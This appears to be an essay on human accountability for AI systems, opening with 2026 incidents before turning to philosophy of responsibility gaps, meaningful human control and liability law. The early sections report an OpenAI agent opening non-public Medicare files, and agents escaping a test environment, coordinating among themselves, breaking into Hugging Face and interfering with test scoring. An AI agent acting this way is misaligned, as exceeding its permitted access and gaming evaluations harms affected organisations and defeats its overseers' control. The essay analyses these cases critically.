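In June 2026 OpenAI asked an unreleased AI agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

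OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff there found the message a day and a half later, confirmed the problem on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September, three months after it happened. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

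A parliamentary committee on AI questioned the company on 6 October. Sam Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* describes the exchange that followed. The case had most of what Bovens asks for:

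| Part | Present? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and forum | Yes, from September | OpenAI, represented by Kwon, faced a parliamentary committee |
| Obligation | Partly | OpenAI chose when to report the breach, and Altman stayed away |
| Explanation and justification | Partly | Kwon explained the delay but conceded that the response "was not good enough" |
| The actor's own conduct | Partly | Kwon answered for the delay more clearly than for running the agent |
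| Questions | Yes | Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach by itself |
| Judgment | Yes | The chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable" |
| Possible consequences | Yes, mostly informal so far | Bad publicity, promised changes and the prospect of new laws |

The obligation was weak because Australia was still considering whether to make companies report AI incidents. Between 12 August and 10 September, OpenAI knew about the breach but the Australian government could not ask it anything. A forum that learns of a harm only when the actor chooses to disclose it can do little until then. OpenAI's informal reasons to cooperate were stronger, since it wants to operate in Australia and needs people there to trust it.

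Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, and had since learned to inform people even when it has only partial information. This explains the month's delay. He also described the breach as accidental, which partly explains how it happened, but not why the company let an agent without the usual safeguards reach outside websites, or why its staff took nearly eight weeks to document the result.

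Nobody has fined or prosecuted OpenAI over the breach. In November the Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It isn't clear whether the breach broke any Australian law, as ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) notes. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident completely unacceptable but said its direct implications were minor.

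OpenAI has changed some of its practices. Kwon promised that the company would notify affected parties immediately, monitor the training of new models more closely, and review tests going back to November 2025. The wider review of possible incidents costs more than US$500,000 a day, and OpenAI has informed over 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

Most of the official consequences would fall on future offenders. On 10 November Albanese's government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident and announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. Officials will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's AI model does harm that the company didn't take reasonable steps to stop. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that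 the recommendations themselves create no reporting duty and set no start date. The government expects to bring its AI standards to parliament in 2027.

The parliamentary committee has since published a final report with 46 recommendations, which don't change the law either. They include deadlines for reporting incidents and a standing parliamentary committee on AI. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee also wants to stop regulators from penalising companies based on certain information they must report, although regulators could still investigate independently. Regulators would give up some possible penalties in return for earlier information. This looks sensible after a case in which the government learned of the breach from the company itself, but it would help only if regulators actually carried out independent investigations.

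The government had to account for its own conduct too. Its emails and text messages became public on 23 November, when Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, tabled them at Senator Fatima Payman's request. In one message, someone from Gallagher's office suggests briefing Australia's AI Safety Institute early in the following week, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The office was anticipating questions, as Bovens describes. In another, the agency's security chief plans to seek an agreement that OpenAI will publish nothing about the breach without the government's consent. The government still hasn't released the full rapid review, and Albanese suggested the reason was national security. So Australians have received only part of the account that each of the two owes them.

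### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI discovered the Australian breaches when it reviewed its earlier training incidents after another breach. In July 2026, a group of its agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that the agents had separate tasks, some of them practically impossible to complete as intended. The agents found a way to communicate and divided the work among themselves, and some tried to interfere with how the test scored them.

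Three employees of METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of AI, conducted an outside investigation and published their findings in August. In DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff credits the company with initiating the investigation and making the results public. But the writer complains that OpenAI limited the scope, so nobody learned, for example, whether the agents would have taken down a hospital's computers to reach their goals.

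An investigator can ask hard questions and publish an unfavourable judgment while working within limits that the actor has set. The actor can use those limits to avoid whatever it least wants to discuss, so such an investigator is a useful but incomplete forum. The same article reports that OpenAI did not disclose another incident even when 31 members of Congress asked, and that it allegedly pressured employees to limit an investigation into that incident. OpenAI disputes the allegation.

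Public authorities can set their own questions, independently of the company. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries into the incident by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a Senate subcommittee, the attorneys general of Florida, Montana, Alabama and California, and a group of state attorneys general acting together. These investigators may have different concerns. A consumer regulator may want to know whether OpenAI misled anyone, while a senator may care more about whether the technology threatens the country.

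OpenAI temporarily lost operational control of its agents in both incidents, but forums could still act because the agents had left the institutions around the company intact. Parliament could hold a hearing, reporters could publish what they found, and state attorneys general could open investigations. OpenAI also kept enough control of its records to search them later; otherwise, Kwon would have had much less to explain. The incidents are good evidence that accountability can survive a brief, local loss of control, but they provide little evidence about a permanent one, in which AI systems might also run the courts' filing systems and the newspapers.

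### "Rogue" agents

Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that Albanese's media release on the rapid review referred to "a rogue AI agent". Much of the press has also used the word "rogue". Several writers object that the word hides the people who built and deployed the agents. Nguyen and her co-authors warn that investigators may end up building the company's defence for it if they concentrate on how a model behaved and neglect what managers decided and how the company designed the model's environment.

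Higgins (2026) argues in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* that calling agents “rogue” excuses companies from responsibility, because AI cannot take independent actions and OpenAI doesn't appear to have restricted its agents from hacking outside servers. In Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026), a technology law scholar makes the more careful argument that companies shouldn't be surprised by such behavior, because computer scientists have known for decades that software with a fixed goal and no specified limits may use any means to reach it.

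Higgins is probably right about the missing safeguards in the Medicare case, but he goes too far if he means that nothing escaped anyone's control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had got around OpenAI's constraints. The former OpenAI employee denies that such a system is simply its user's tool, and writes that the agents understood that OpenAI hadn't sanctioned what they were doing. It is accurate to say that the agents escaped, but OpenAI still has to explain why its constraints failed, just as a zoo has to explain how a tiger got out.

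The complaint is about the fourth part of Bovens's list, the actor's own conduct. "The agent went rogue" describes what the agent did, while OpenAI's conduct includes the tests it chose to run, the safeguards it removed, how closely it watched, and how long it waited before telling anyone. The company can truthfully say it didn't intend a breach and still have to answer for all of this. Surprise also becomes a weaker excuse with each incident. A company may not have foreseen its first escaped agent, but it can hardly say the same after writing to a hundred organisations.

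The law can make such an excuse more or less useful. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* explains that one offence in the main US hacking statute requires intentional or knowing access, which may be hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its software would do. In California, a defendant in a civil case can no longer argue that the AI acted autonomously, though other defences remain. Australia's proposed offence would depend on whether the company took reasonable steps, so a court would have to examine the company's conduct even if everyone agreed that the agent had gone rogue.

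It is hard to tell how much damage the word "rogue" has done. Albanese used it and still went on to propose penalties for companies. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Nobody has yet pointed to an inquiry that failed because of the word, but the American inquiries are unfinished.

### Three things "humans accountable" can mean

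The requirement that humans remain accountable for what AI systems decide could be any of three claims:

- **The decision claim:** for each decision an AI system makes, some human can be called on to explain and justify that decision.
- **The system claim:** for each AI system, some human answers for using it and for how it behaves overall.
- **The power claim:** the people who develop AI systems or rule with them answer to the people whom the systems affect.

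These claims are independent of one another. A dictator might make an officer justify to him every decision his AI police make, and have the officer shot if the reasons were bad. This would meet the decision claim, but the dictator would answer to nobody. A company meets the system claim if its director explains the system's record to shareholders every quarter, but the people the system has harmed may have no way to question her.

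OpenAI's appearance in Sydney best fits the system claim, because Kwon answered for how the company had handled its agents. It also partly met the power claim, since he answered before elected representatives of the people affected. It fits the decision claim least. No human had decided that the agent should open those files, so Kwon could not give anyone's reasons for opening them.

The decision claim requires that when somebody asks about a decision, a human can find out why the system made it and can defend or condemn it. This is demanding, but it does not require people to check every decision, because accountability applies after the fact and most decisions never lead to a question. If people had to check every run in OpenAI's review and spent one minute on each, a billion runs would occupy more than 9,000 people full time for a year.

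Arguments about control and accountability often concern only one of these claims:

| Argument | Claim it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| Nobody can fairly answer for what they could not foresee or control, which leaves a responsibility gap | Decision |
| A company can answer for a system it cannot stop, for example under strict liability, which requires no fault | System |
| An official who approves an AI system's recommendation is accountable for it | Decision |
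| Someone could control AI systems completely and answer to nobody | Power |
| People could still answer for AI systems after handing over control for good | System, and power if the answers go to those affected |
| A future without accountable humans is not a good one | Any of the three, and its defenders have to choose |

The woman from the mountain town asked why her ward had closed, which sounds like a request under the decision claim. Perhaps the health minister could say only that the planner tends to close wards with fewer than two hundred births a year, that the minister knew this when she renewed its contract, and that she believed the lives it saved elsewhere justified the risk. The woman would then have an answer under the system claim, and a judge could ask why the limit wasn't a hundred. The woman might not have got much more from the old ministry, where a committee could have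 closed the ward under a rule nobody remembered writing.

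## Whether accountability requires control

The health minister in the country with the closed ward has another defence available. She never decided to close the ward and couldn't have predicted that the planner would close it, so it seems unfair to hold her responsible. Philosophers have made this defence into a general argument about AI systems:

1. Holding someone responsible for an outcome is fair only if they controlled it.
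2. Nobody controls the particular decisions of a sufficiently autonomous AI system.
3. So it is not fair to hold anyone responsible for those decisions or for what comes of them.

If this is right, many harms will leave a responsibility gap, in which it will seem that someone should be responsible but it will be unfair to hold any human responsible. People who had lost control of AI systems could not fairly be held accountable for the systems' decisions, so human accountability would depend on human control.

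### Learning machines and killer robots

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) applied this reasoning to machines that keep learning while they work. Matthias starts with ordinary objects. If a woman burns her house down with a candle, she is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because she had no control over that. Similarly, a machine's manual describes what the machine will do, and the operator accepts responsibility for that behavior by switching the machine on.

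Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own rules. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and steers accordingly. It drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sensible and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle was using data it had gathered only after landing. In another example, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted or prevented that either.

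Programmers once wrote every instruction themselves and could find and fix any error. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so its makers can only test it. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to improve. Matthias describes the programmer as gradually becoming a "creator of software organisms". He also thinks that human supervisors often can't help, because the machine is faster or better informed. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas. These areas need the program because they have no experienced pathologist, so no pathologist can check its results.

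Matthias concludes that society cannot do without such machines and must find a way to deal with the gap. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, starts from similar premises and concludes that using autonomous weapons in war would be unethical. He imagines an aircraft flown by an AI system that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The system hasn't malfunctioned, and perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom they should charge when an AI system does it.

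The programmers may have been careful, and may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes picks the wrong targets. A system that learns from experience can also make choices that its programmers neither intended nor foresaw. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Sparrow argues that the more an aircraft really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commanding officer who sent it up for its choices. Armies hold whoever orders artillery fire responsible for shells that land off target, because that person knew the risk. The officer also knew there was a risk, but the aircraft, unlike a shell, makes choices about what to hit.

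The last candidate for blame is the aircraft itself. Sparrow thinks punishment has to make its target suffer, in a way that could move other people to pity or remorse, and he can't see how anyone could do that to a machine. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using robots, which was to avoid risking soldiers' lives.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why that person acted. So an army that uses autonomous weapons will either wrong the dead, because nobody answers for killing them, or wrong the commanding officer by punishing her for something she couldn't control.

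Both philosophers use "responsible" broadly. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. He counts people as responsible if they should be able to explain their intentions, or if others may rightly resent them. But blame and explanation may not require the same control. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer of the lift might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but sets this aside as "a different point". That point may matter most to the woman from the mountain town, since her best hope of an answer is to ask why the ministry used the planner at all.

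### Luck and the power to do otherwise

In his essay *Moral Luck*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel examined the idea that we shouldn't judge people morally for anything that is due to factors beyond their control. Philosophers now call this the control principle, and it closely resembles the first premise. Nagel noticed that we constantly make such judgments, even though the principle sounds obvious.

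Two hospital managers might buy the same AI system for sorting emergency patients and skip the same safety test to save a week. At one hospital, no patient of the kind the system misjudges ever comes in. At the other, one comes in on the first night and dies. Most people would blame the second manager more, although neither controlled which patients came in. Luck also affects the situations people face and the characters they have. Nagel feared that if we ignored everything people didn't control, there would be almost nothing left to judge them for.

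Nagel thought the conflict had no easy solution, but he didn't conclude that the principle is false. Some philosophers reply that the two managers are equally to blame, and that the death merely draws attention to the second one's fault. On either view, both managers are to blame for skipping the test, which was within their control. Nobody completely controls an outcome, with or without AI, so responsibility can't require complete control.

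In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) mentions moral luck but assumes that responsibility requires some control, because there would be little justification for building systems we couldn't control at all. This is a good reason not to build them, but it doesn't show that people who built one anyway would be blameless.

Perhaps someone controls an action only if they could have done otherwise. Matthias seems to accept this, because his definition requires a responsible person to choose among available alternatives. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a kind of case that counts against it. In one version, a clerk named Ruth is wondering whether to send a rival's medical file to a newspaper. A surgeon who wants the file published has secretly put a device in her brain. If she were about to decide against sending the file, the device would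 make her decide to send it. Ruth thinks it over, decides out of spite to send the file, and sends it, so the device never does anything.

Ruth couldn't have avoided sending the file, but she seems entirely to blame, because she acted for her own reasons and the device played no part in what she did. Critics ask how the device could predict what she would decide. If some earlier sign made her decision certain, they doubt that she decided freely, and if it didn't, she might still have decided not to send the file. Philosophers still argue about this, but the case at least shows that the power to do otherwise isn't obviously necessary for blame.

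Matthias cites John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 book *Responsibility and Control* for his own account of control. They think that people need only what they call guidance control to be responsible. Someone has guidance control of an action if it comes from a way of deciding that is her own and that responds to reasons. She must be able to recognise reasons, including moral ones, and to act on at least some of them. In one of their examples, a learner turns right in a car with dual controls. The instructor doesn't interfere, but would have taken over if she had tried to turn any other way. She guides the car to the right, even though she couldn't have made it go anywhere else.

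This doesn't yet answer Sparrow, because the decision to bomb the soldiers came from the aircraft, not from the officer's own way of deciding. We need to know whether people can have guidance control through a machine, especially one whose reasons they cannot follow.

A diplomat who speaks no Korean may negotiate through an interpreter. She doesn't know how he translates her sentences, but if he reliably conveys what she says, the offers are hers, and she is to blame if they are insulting. If he starts making offers of his own, she has lost control of the talks, even if his offers are better than hers. To keep control, she needs him to respond to her reasons, and she needs some evidence that he does, such as a second interpreter or a treaty that contains what she asked for, but she doesn't need to understand how he works.

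An AI system can similarly carry out someone's purposes by steps that she couldn't follow. But if she can't tell which purposes it is serving, she isn't guiding its decisions. She controls only whether to keep trusting it, though others can still ask her to defend that decision.

Khomkhunsorn borrows a distinction between strong control, which is full and direct, and weak control, which may be partial or indirect. This distinction explains why the argument for responsibility gaps is more persuasive than it should be. We may grant that people are responsible only for things over which they had at least weak control, and nobody has strong control over what an autonomous system decides. But the conclusion that nobody is responsible for those decisions follows only if "control" means the same thing in both premises.

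### The decision to use the system

Himmelreich (2019) rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. A commander can launch an autonomous aircraft or leave it in the hangar, where it will harm no one. He takes this as a step towards the more general idea that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command.

Control of this sort isn't enough for blame. A mother had some control over whether her son was born, but she isn't to blame if he robs a bank at forty. Whether the commander is to blame also depends on what she knew about the risk and why she took it. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, argue against a related proposal, that people who knowingly gamble on a machine are responsible if it goes wrong. They point out that a tourist who knows she might be mugged, and takes due care, isn't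 responsible for being mugged. The commander's case is different, because the tourist mainly risks her own safety and the mugger is to blame, while the commander puts other people at risk and nobody else acts between her order and the bombing. But the example does show that knowing about a risk isn't enough to make someone blameworthy, because the risk also has to be unreasonable.

Sparrow accepts that an officer is responsible for stray shells, although she doesn't control exactly where they fall. He thinks the aircraft is different because her orders influence what it does without determining it. He says it "could" attack the wrong target in some deeper sense, which he admits is "somewhat mysterious". That is a weak basis for treating the two cases differently. If the aircraft hit the wrong people less often than artillery does, it would be odd to hold the officer responsible for the artillery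 but not for the aircraft.

He also compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Commanders don't control what child soldiers do, and the children are too young to be fully responsible, but we still don't think the commanders are blameless. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children and using them in combat. The charge concerned his decision to use children, so prosecutors didn't have to show that he controlled any particular shot.

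The officer also decides where and when to use the weapon. Miller argues that the unpredictability of weapons that learn by themselves doesn't necessarily rule out their use under restricted conditions. The officer might, for example, confine one to a stretch of open sea with no civilian ships. Sending the same weapon over a city would be a much worse decision, even if its individual choices were just as hard to predict at sea.

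Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, make a similar point about blame in general. A drunk driver may have had no control over his car when he crashed, but he is to blame because he got into it drunk. Sometimes someone else is to blame, such as a saboteur who damaged the brakes. Negligent engineers may be to blame for a self-driving car's crash even though they were nowhere near it. If nobody was negligent at any stage, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks regard the crash as an accident, as when the sun blinds a careful driver. They think there is no responsibility gap in either case.

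They even think that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define one as a case in which blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, they argue, there is a reason to blame someone, and there cannot be a reason to do something impossible. This last step is doubtful, because a man who insulted his brother seems to have a reason to apologise even if the brother died in the night. There is also nothing incoherent about a harm for which it only seems that someone should be responsible, though that impression may be false.

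In practice, we also can't always tell negligence from accident. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, note that society has standards of reasonable care for bridges and buildings, but that lawyers are still debating whether it can set standards for AI systems in the same way. A harm may look like an accident only because nobody has decided what precautions to require.

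Other cases raise the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's designers had made mistakes. Several people were responsible, and the problem was to decide how responsible each was. Many harms from AI systems probably resemble this one. They need to be investigated well, and the investigation might fail, but they don't show that nobody is responsible.

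### Meaningful human control in an emergency department

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the political debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave it a more exact sense by adapting guidance control to machines. They set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
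- Tracing: it is possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in designing or operating it, who understands what it can do and what part they play.

Meaningful human control is different from operational control, because neither of its conditions requires an off-switch. A system might meet both conditions even if it runs too fast for anyone to stop, and it might fail both despite having an off-switch.

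Suppose a 58-year-old woman with diabetes comes to an emergency department with nausea and an aching jaw. An AI system gives her low priority. She is having a heart attack, and she dies in the waiting room before a doctor sees her.

The system had learned from ten years of hospital records to predict how quickly staff would treat each patient. Staff had often failed to recognise heart attacks in women, so the system learned to repeat their mistakes. The software worked as its makers intended, but it failed the tracking condition because it responded to what staff used to do rather than to the doctors' aim of putting the patients in most danger first.

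It also failed the tracing condition, because nobody with the authority to hold the system back understood what it was likely to do. The nurse on duty had a leaflet that gave the system's overall accuracy and didn't mention women. The IT department knew about the weakness from a test in March but thought the decision to go ahead was the board's. The board had bought the system based on a summary that left out the test.

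The hospital could meet the tracing condition by having a senior doctor study the tests, decide where to use the system, and sign the decision. It could meet the tracking condition by retraining the system on what happened to patients afterwards. If the hospital only appointed the doctor, she would have to answer for needless deaths, but they would continue. Retraining alone would reduce deaths, but when a patient did die, nobody could say why the hospital had accepted the risk.

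Even without either change, some people may have been at fault. The board should have asked for the test results, and the IT department should have sent them. A hospital's failure to meet the tracing condition is often somebody's fault.

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes an experiment on how ordinary people judge a similar case. The 520 participants read about a triage system whose mistake killed a patient. Whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions affected how much they blamed the hospital's IT staff and board, but not how much they blamed the nurse. The abstract interprets this as blame moving up the chain of decisions. The effects were fairly small, explaining roughly 2% and 3% of the variation in ratings, and they show whom people blame rather than whom it is fair to blame. But the participants seemed to accept that people can be responsible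 for a decision they took no direct part in.

### Systems that know better than any doctor

Imagine a later version of the triage system sends a young man with a mild headache straight for a brain scan. The doctors see no reason for this, but the scan finds a bleed. The system had detected some pattern in his speech, pulse and blood tests that nobody can describe.

The system still met the tracking condition because it responded to the danger the patient was in, which is what the doctors care about. The pattern was only evidence of that danger. The doctors can check how well the system works without understanding the pattern, by comparing death rates before and after the hospital introduced it. So a system can track people's reasons while understanding the facts much better than they do.

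An AI system that decides which patients to treat first is harder to evaluate when its decisions depend on moral as well as medical judgments. If it makes a man of ninety wait behind a boy with a broken wrist, it may have correctly determined that the man is in no danger, or it may give too little weight to the lives of old people. Doctors who have usually been wrong when they disagreed with the system will have trouble telling whether it is making a better medical judgment than theirs or a moral judgment they would reject.

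The tracing condition is even harder to meet. No doctor understands the system's individual decisions, but one could understand its record, including how often it goes wrong and with which patients. Matthias doesn't think such knowledge settles who is responsible, because statistics can't rule out errors. But people can answer for taking a risk even when errors remain possible. Suppose the senior doctor knows that the system misses one heart attack in 900 and that the nurses used to miss one in 200. She meets the system claim, because she can explain why she chose the system and others can fairly blame her if her reasons were bad. But she doesn't meet the decision claim, because she can't explain why the system missed this particular heart attack.

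The record covers only patients like those the system has already seen, so she has little idea what the system will do if a new disease arrives. A court may also find it hard to question her. If it doubts a surgeon's explanation, it can ask another surgeon, but when a system outperforms every doctor, there may be no human expert who can tell whether its mistake was reasonable. As systems improve, they may track people's reasons better while fewer people understand the systems well enough for tracing.

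### Four responsibility gaps

The argument from control mostly concerns blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that there are at least four responsibility gaps, with different causes:

- A culpability gap arises when nobody is blameworthy for a harm. An example is an avoidable crash involving a self-driving system that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to tell a patient why she thinks he is ill.
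- A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation for a public body's decision. In some US states, private contractors could not or would not explain mistakes in the software that allocated welfare benefits.
- An active responsibility gap arises when people who build or use AI systems don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. One example is a manager who sincerely believes that her product's effect on users' privacy isn't her concern.

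The public accountability gap often comes less from machine autonomy than from hidden human decisions and data shared between agencies. Officials with discretion over benefits used to deal with citizens in person. As software takes over, much of that discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, whose work courts and the public rarely see. Some are employed by private companies that don't want to reveal how their products work. A mistake in the data may also pass through several agencies before it affects anyone, so the citizen doesn't know whom to ask.

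Those programmers may have complete control of their software. Parliament could make them explain it by changing the law on trade secrets, without giving anyone more control over the software. So accountability can be missing for reasons other than a lack of control over the machine. Khomkhunsorn denies that there is a culpability gap but still thinks there is an accountability gap, partly because people who rely on AI systems may stop thinking of the results as their own.

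### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose talking about control gaps instead of responsibility gaps. An agent has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A drunk driver has a control gap, but a careful driver blinded by the sun doesn't. A machine may be unable to recognise moral reasons, but it should behave as if it did, at least well enough to keep the risk to others acceptable. Its designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to ensure this and may be to blame if they don't.

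This advice is useful to engineers because they can act on it before anyone gets hurt. But it concerns the machine's control of its own conduct, not people's control of the machine. A hospital planner that made excellent decisions might have no control gap even if nobody could ever stop it. Humans could therefore lose operational control permanently even if engineers closed the control gaps.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than his colleagues gets no "moral discount" when he does something wrong. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the employee can be blameworthy and the machine presumably can't. But it does point to a question that control gaps leave out, which is who accepted the triage system's risks and why. The family of a woman who dies in the waiting room can reasonably ask this even if the risks are acceptable. Somebody has to answer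 them, even if a good answer would show that nobody deserves blame.

### What people have to control

Different kinds of responsibility require control of different things:

| Kind of responsibility | What the person must control |
|---|---|
| Blameworthiness for a harm | Their own conduct, at a time when they could have foreseen the risk |
| Explaining why a system made a decision | Nothing, but they need access to its reasons |
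| Justifying the use of the system | Whether or how to use it, at some point |
| Preventing further harm | The system, or something else that can limit the harm now |
| Liability | Perhaps nothing, since the law can impose it without fault |

Losing control of a system changes a person's future duties more than her accountability for past decisions. An engineer who can no longer stop a system has no duty to stop it, though she may have a duty to warn people. She can still explain why she released it, and if she released it carelessly, losing control of it doesn't make her less blameworthy.

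The argument from control does succeed against the demand that some human justify each AI decision as if it were their own. The senior doctor never decided to make the woman with the aching jaw wait, so she has no reasons of her own for that decision. At best, she can find out the system's reasons and say whether they were good. If nobody can find out those reasons, the decision claim fails for that case, even if the hospital can switch the system off at any time.

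Accountability also requires the forum to have some control over the person it holds to account. It is fair to ask the health minister why she renewed the planner's contract, whether or not she can control the planner. But if she can ignore a judge's summons without consequence, she isn't accountable for the closed ward, however much control she had.

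## Accountability without control

Courts and parliaments regularly hold people accountable for events they couldn't have prevented. Anyone who thinks accountability requires control must argue either that these practices are unfair or that the people held accountable had some control. If the practices are mostly fair and those people had little control, people could also be accountable for AI systems they cannot direct or stop.

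### Lions, buses and farmland

Suppose a man keeps a lion behind a strong fence. A landslide that no geologist had predicted flattens the fence, and the lion mauls a neighbour. The man was careful, but in many places he would still have to compensate her, because courts apply strict liability to owners of dangerous animals. She doesn't need to show that he meant harm or failed to take reasonable precautions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 316* (2025), gives certain products and abnormally dangerous activities as further examples of strict liability.

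The usual justification is that he brought the lion there for his own benefit and exposed her to a risk she didn't choose. This is a reason to make him pay even if he did nothing wrong. The same reasoning could apply to a company that profits from an AI agent it can't fully control. The justification is weaker where people impose similar risks on one another, as drivers do, so it may weaken once nearly everyone uses such agents.

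Under vicarious liability, employers must pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*, an English case from 1862, a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and damaged it. His employer had given its drivers written orders not to obstruct other buses. The company still had to pay, because he was doing the job it had hired him to do, even though he did it in a forbidden way.

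This rule is hard to apply to AI systems because it requires an employee to have committed a legal wrong, and software can't commit one. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about fares for bereaved passengers. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. This defence was odd because the airline would have been liable for a human employee who gave the same advice. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) reports that the customer was awarded C$812. The tribunal also found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so the case didn't depend on strict liability.

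Ministers answer for thousands of officials they have never met. In 1954 Sir Thomas Dugdale, Britain's agriculture minister, resigned over Crichel Down, farmland in Dorset that the government had bought for bombing practice. His officials had arranged to let it to a new tenant without giving the former owners a fair chance to get it back. The Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, told Parliament that a minister didn't have to defend officials who had acted without his knowledge and in a way he disapproved of, but still had to explain to Parliament what had gone wrong. Some historians think Dugdale had supported his officials' policy, so he may not be a good example of a blameless minister. But Maxwell Fyfe's rule doesn't depend on Dugdale's case, and under it a minister can be accountable without being to blame.

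Ministers have also avoided being held accountable. After prisoners escaped from Parkhurst jail in 1995, the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, dismissed the head of the prison service and kept his own job, on the grounds that he was responsible for policy and the service for operations. The health minister in the country with the closed ward could likewise say that she set the planner's goals and that closing a ward was an operational matter. Parliament could summon the head of the prison service, but if an AI system runs the operations, somebody has to appoint a person to answer for them.

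### Dog handlers and commanders

In *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, Deane Baker compares an autonomous weapon to a dog. Once released, a dog makes its own decisions, but if it attacks the wrong person, people expect its handler to answer for it. Principles into Practice's *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, a training aid for British defence teams, develops the comparison. If you look after a neighbour's dog and it bites someone, you are accountable because you were in charge. Your neighbour shares the accountability if she forgot to tell you that the dog hates postmen. The authorities may have the dog killed to protect the public, but nobody regards this as punishing the dog.

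An officer can also confine a weapon to a small area or a short period, much as a handler can keep a dog on a short leash in a crowd and a longer one in a field.

Baker's analogy is convincing partly because people have lived with dogs for thousands of years. A handler knows roughly what a frightened dog will do, and a trained dog usually comes when called. The operator of a new AI weapon is more like someone minding an animal of a species nobody has kept before. If the animal does something no one has ever seen, the strongest complaint against her is that she agreed to mind it. The training aid also claims that there are no circumstances in which accountability is an issue with animals. This is too strong if accountability includes blame, because a handler who did everything right may owe people an explanation without deserving blame.

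Criminal courts usually require a commander to have had more control than this before they convict him. In 1945 an American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita of failing to control troops who had massacred civilians in the Philippines. His lawyers said that American attacks had cut him off from his troops. The US Supreme Court refused to intervene, and the army hanged him. In his dissent, Justice Frank Murphy objected that the United States was condemning Yamashita for disorganisation that it had largely created.

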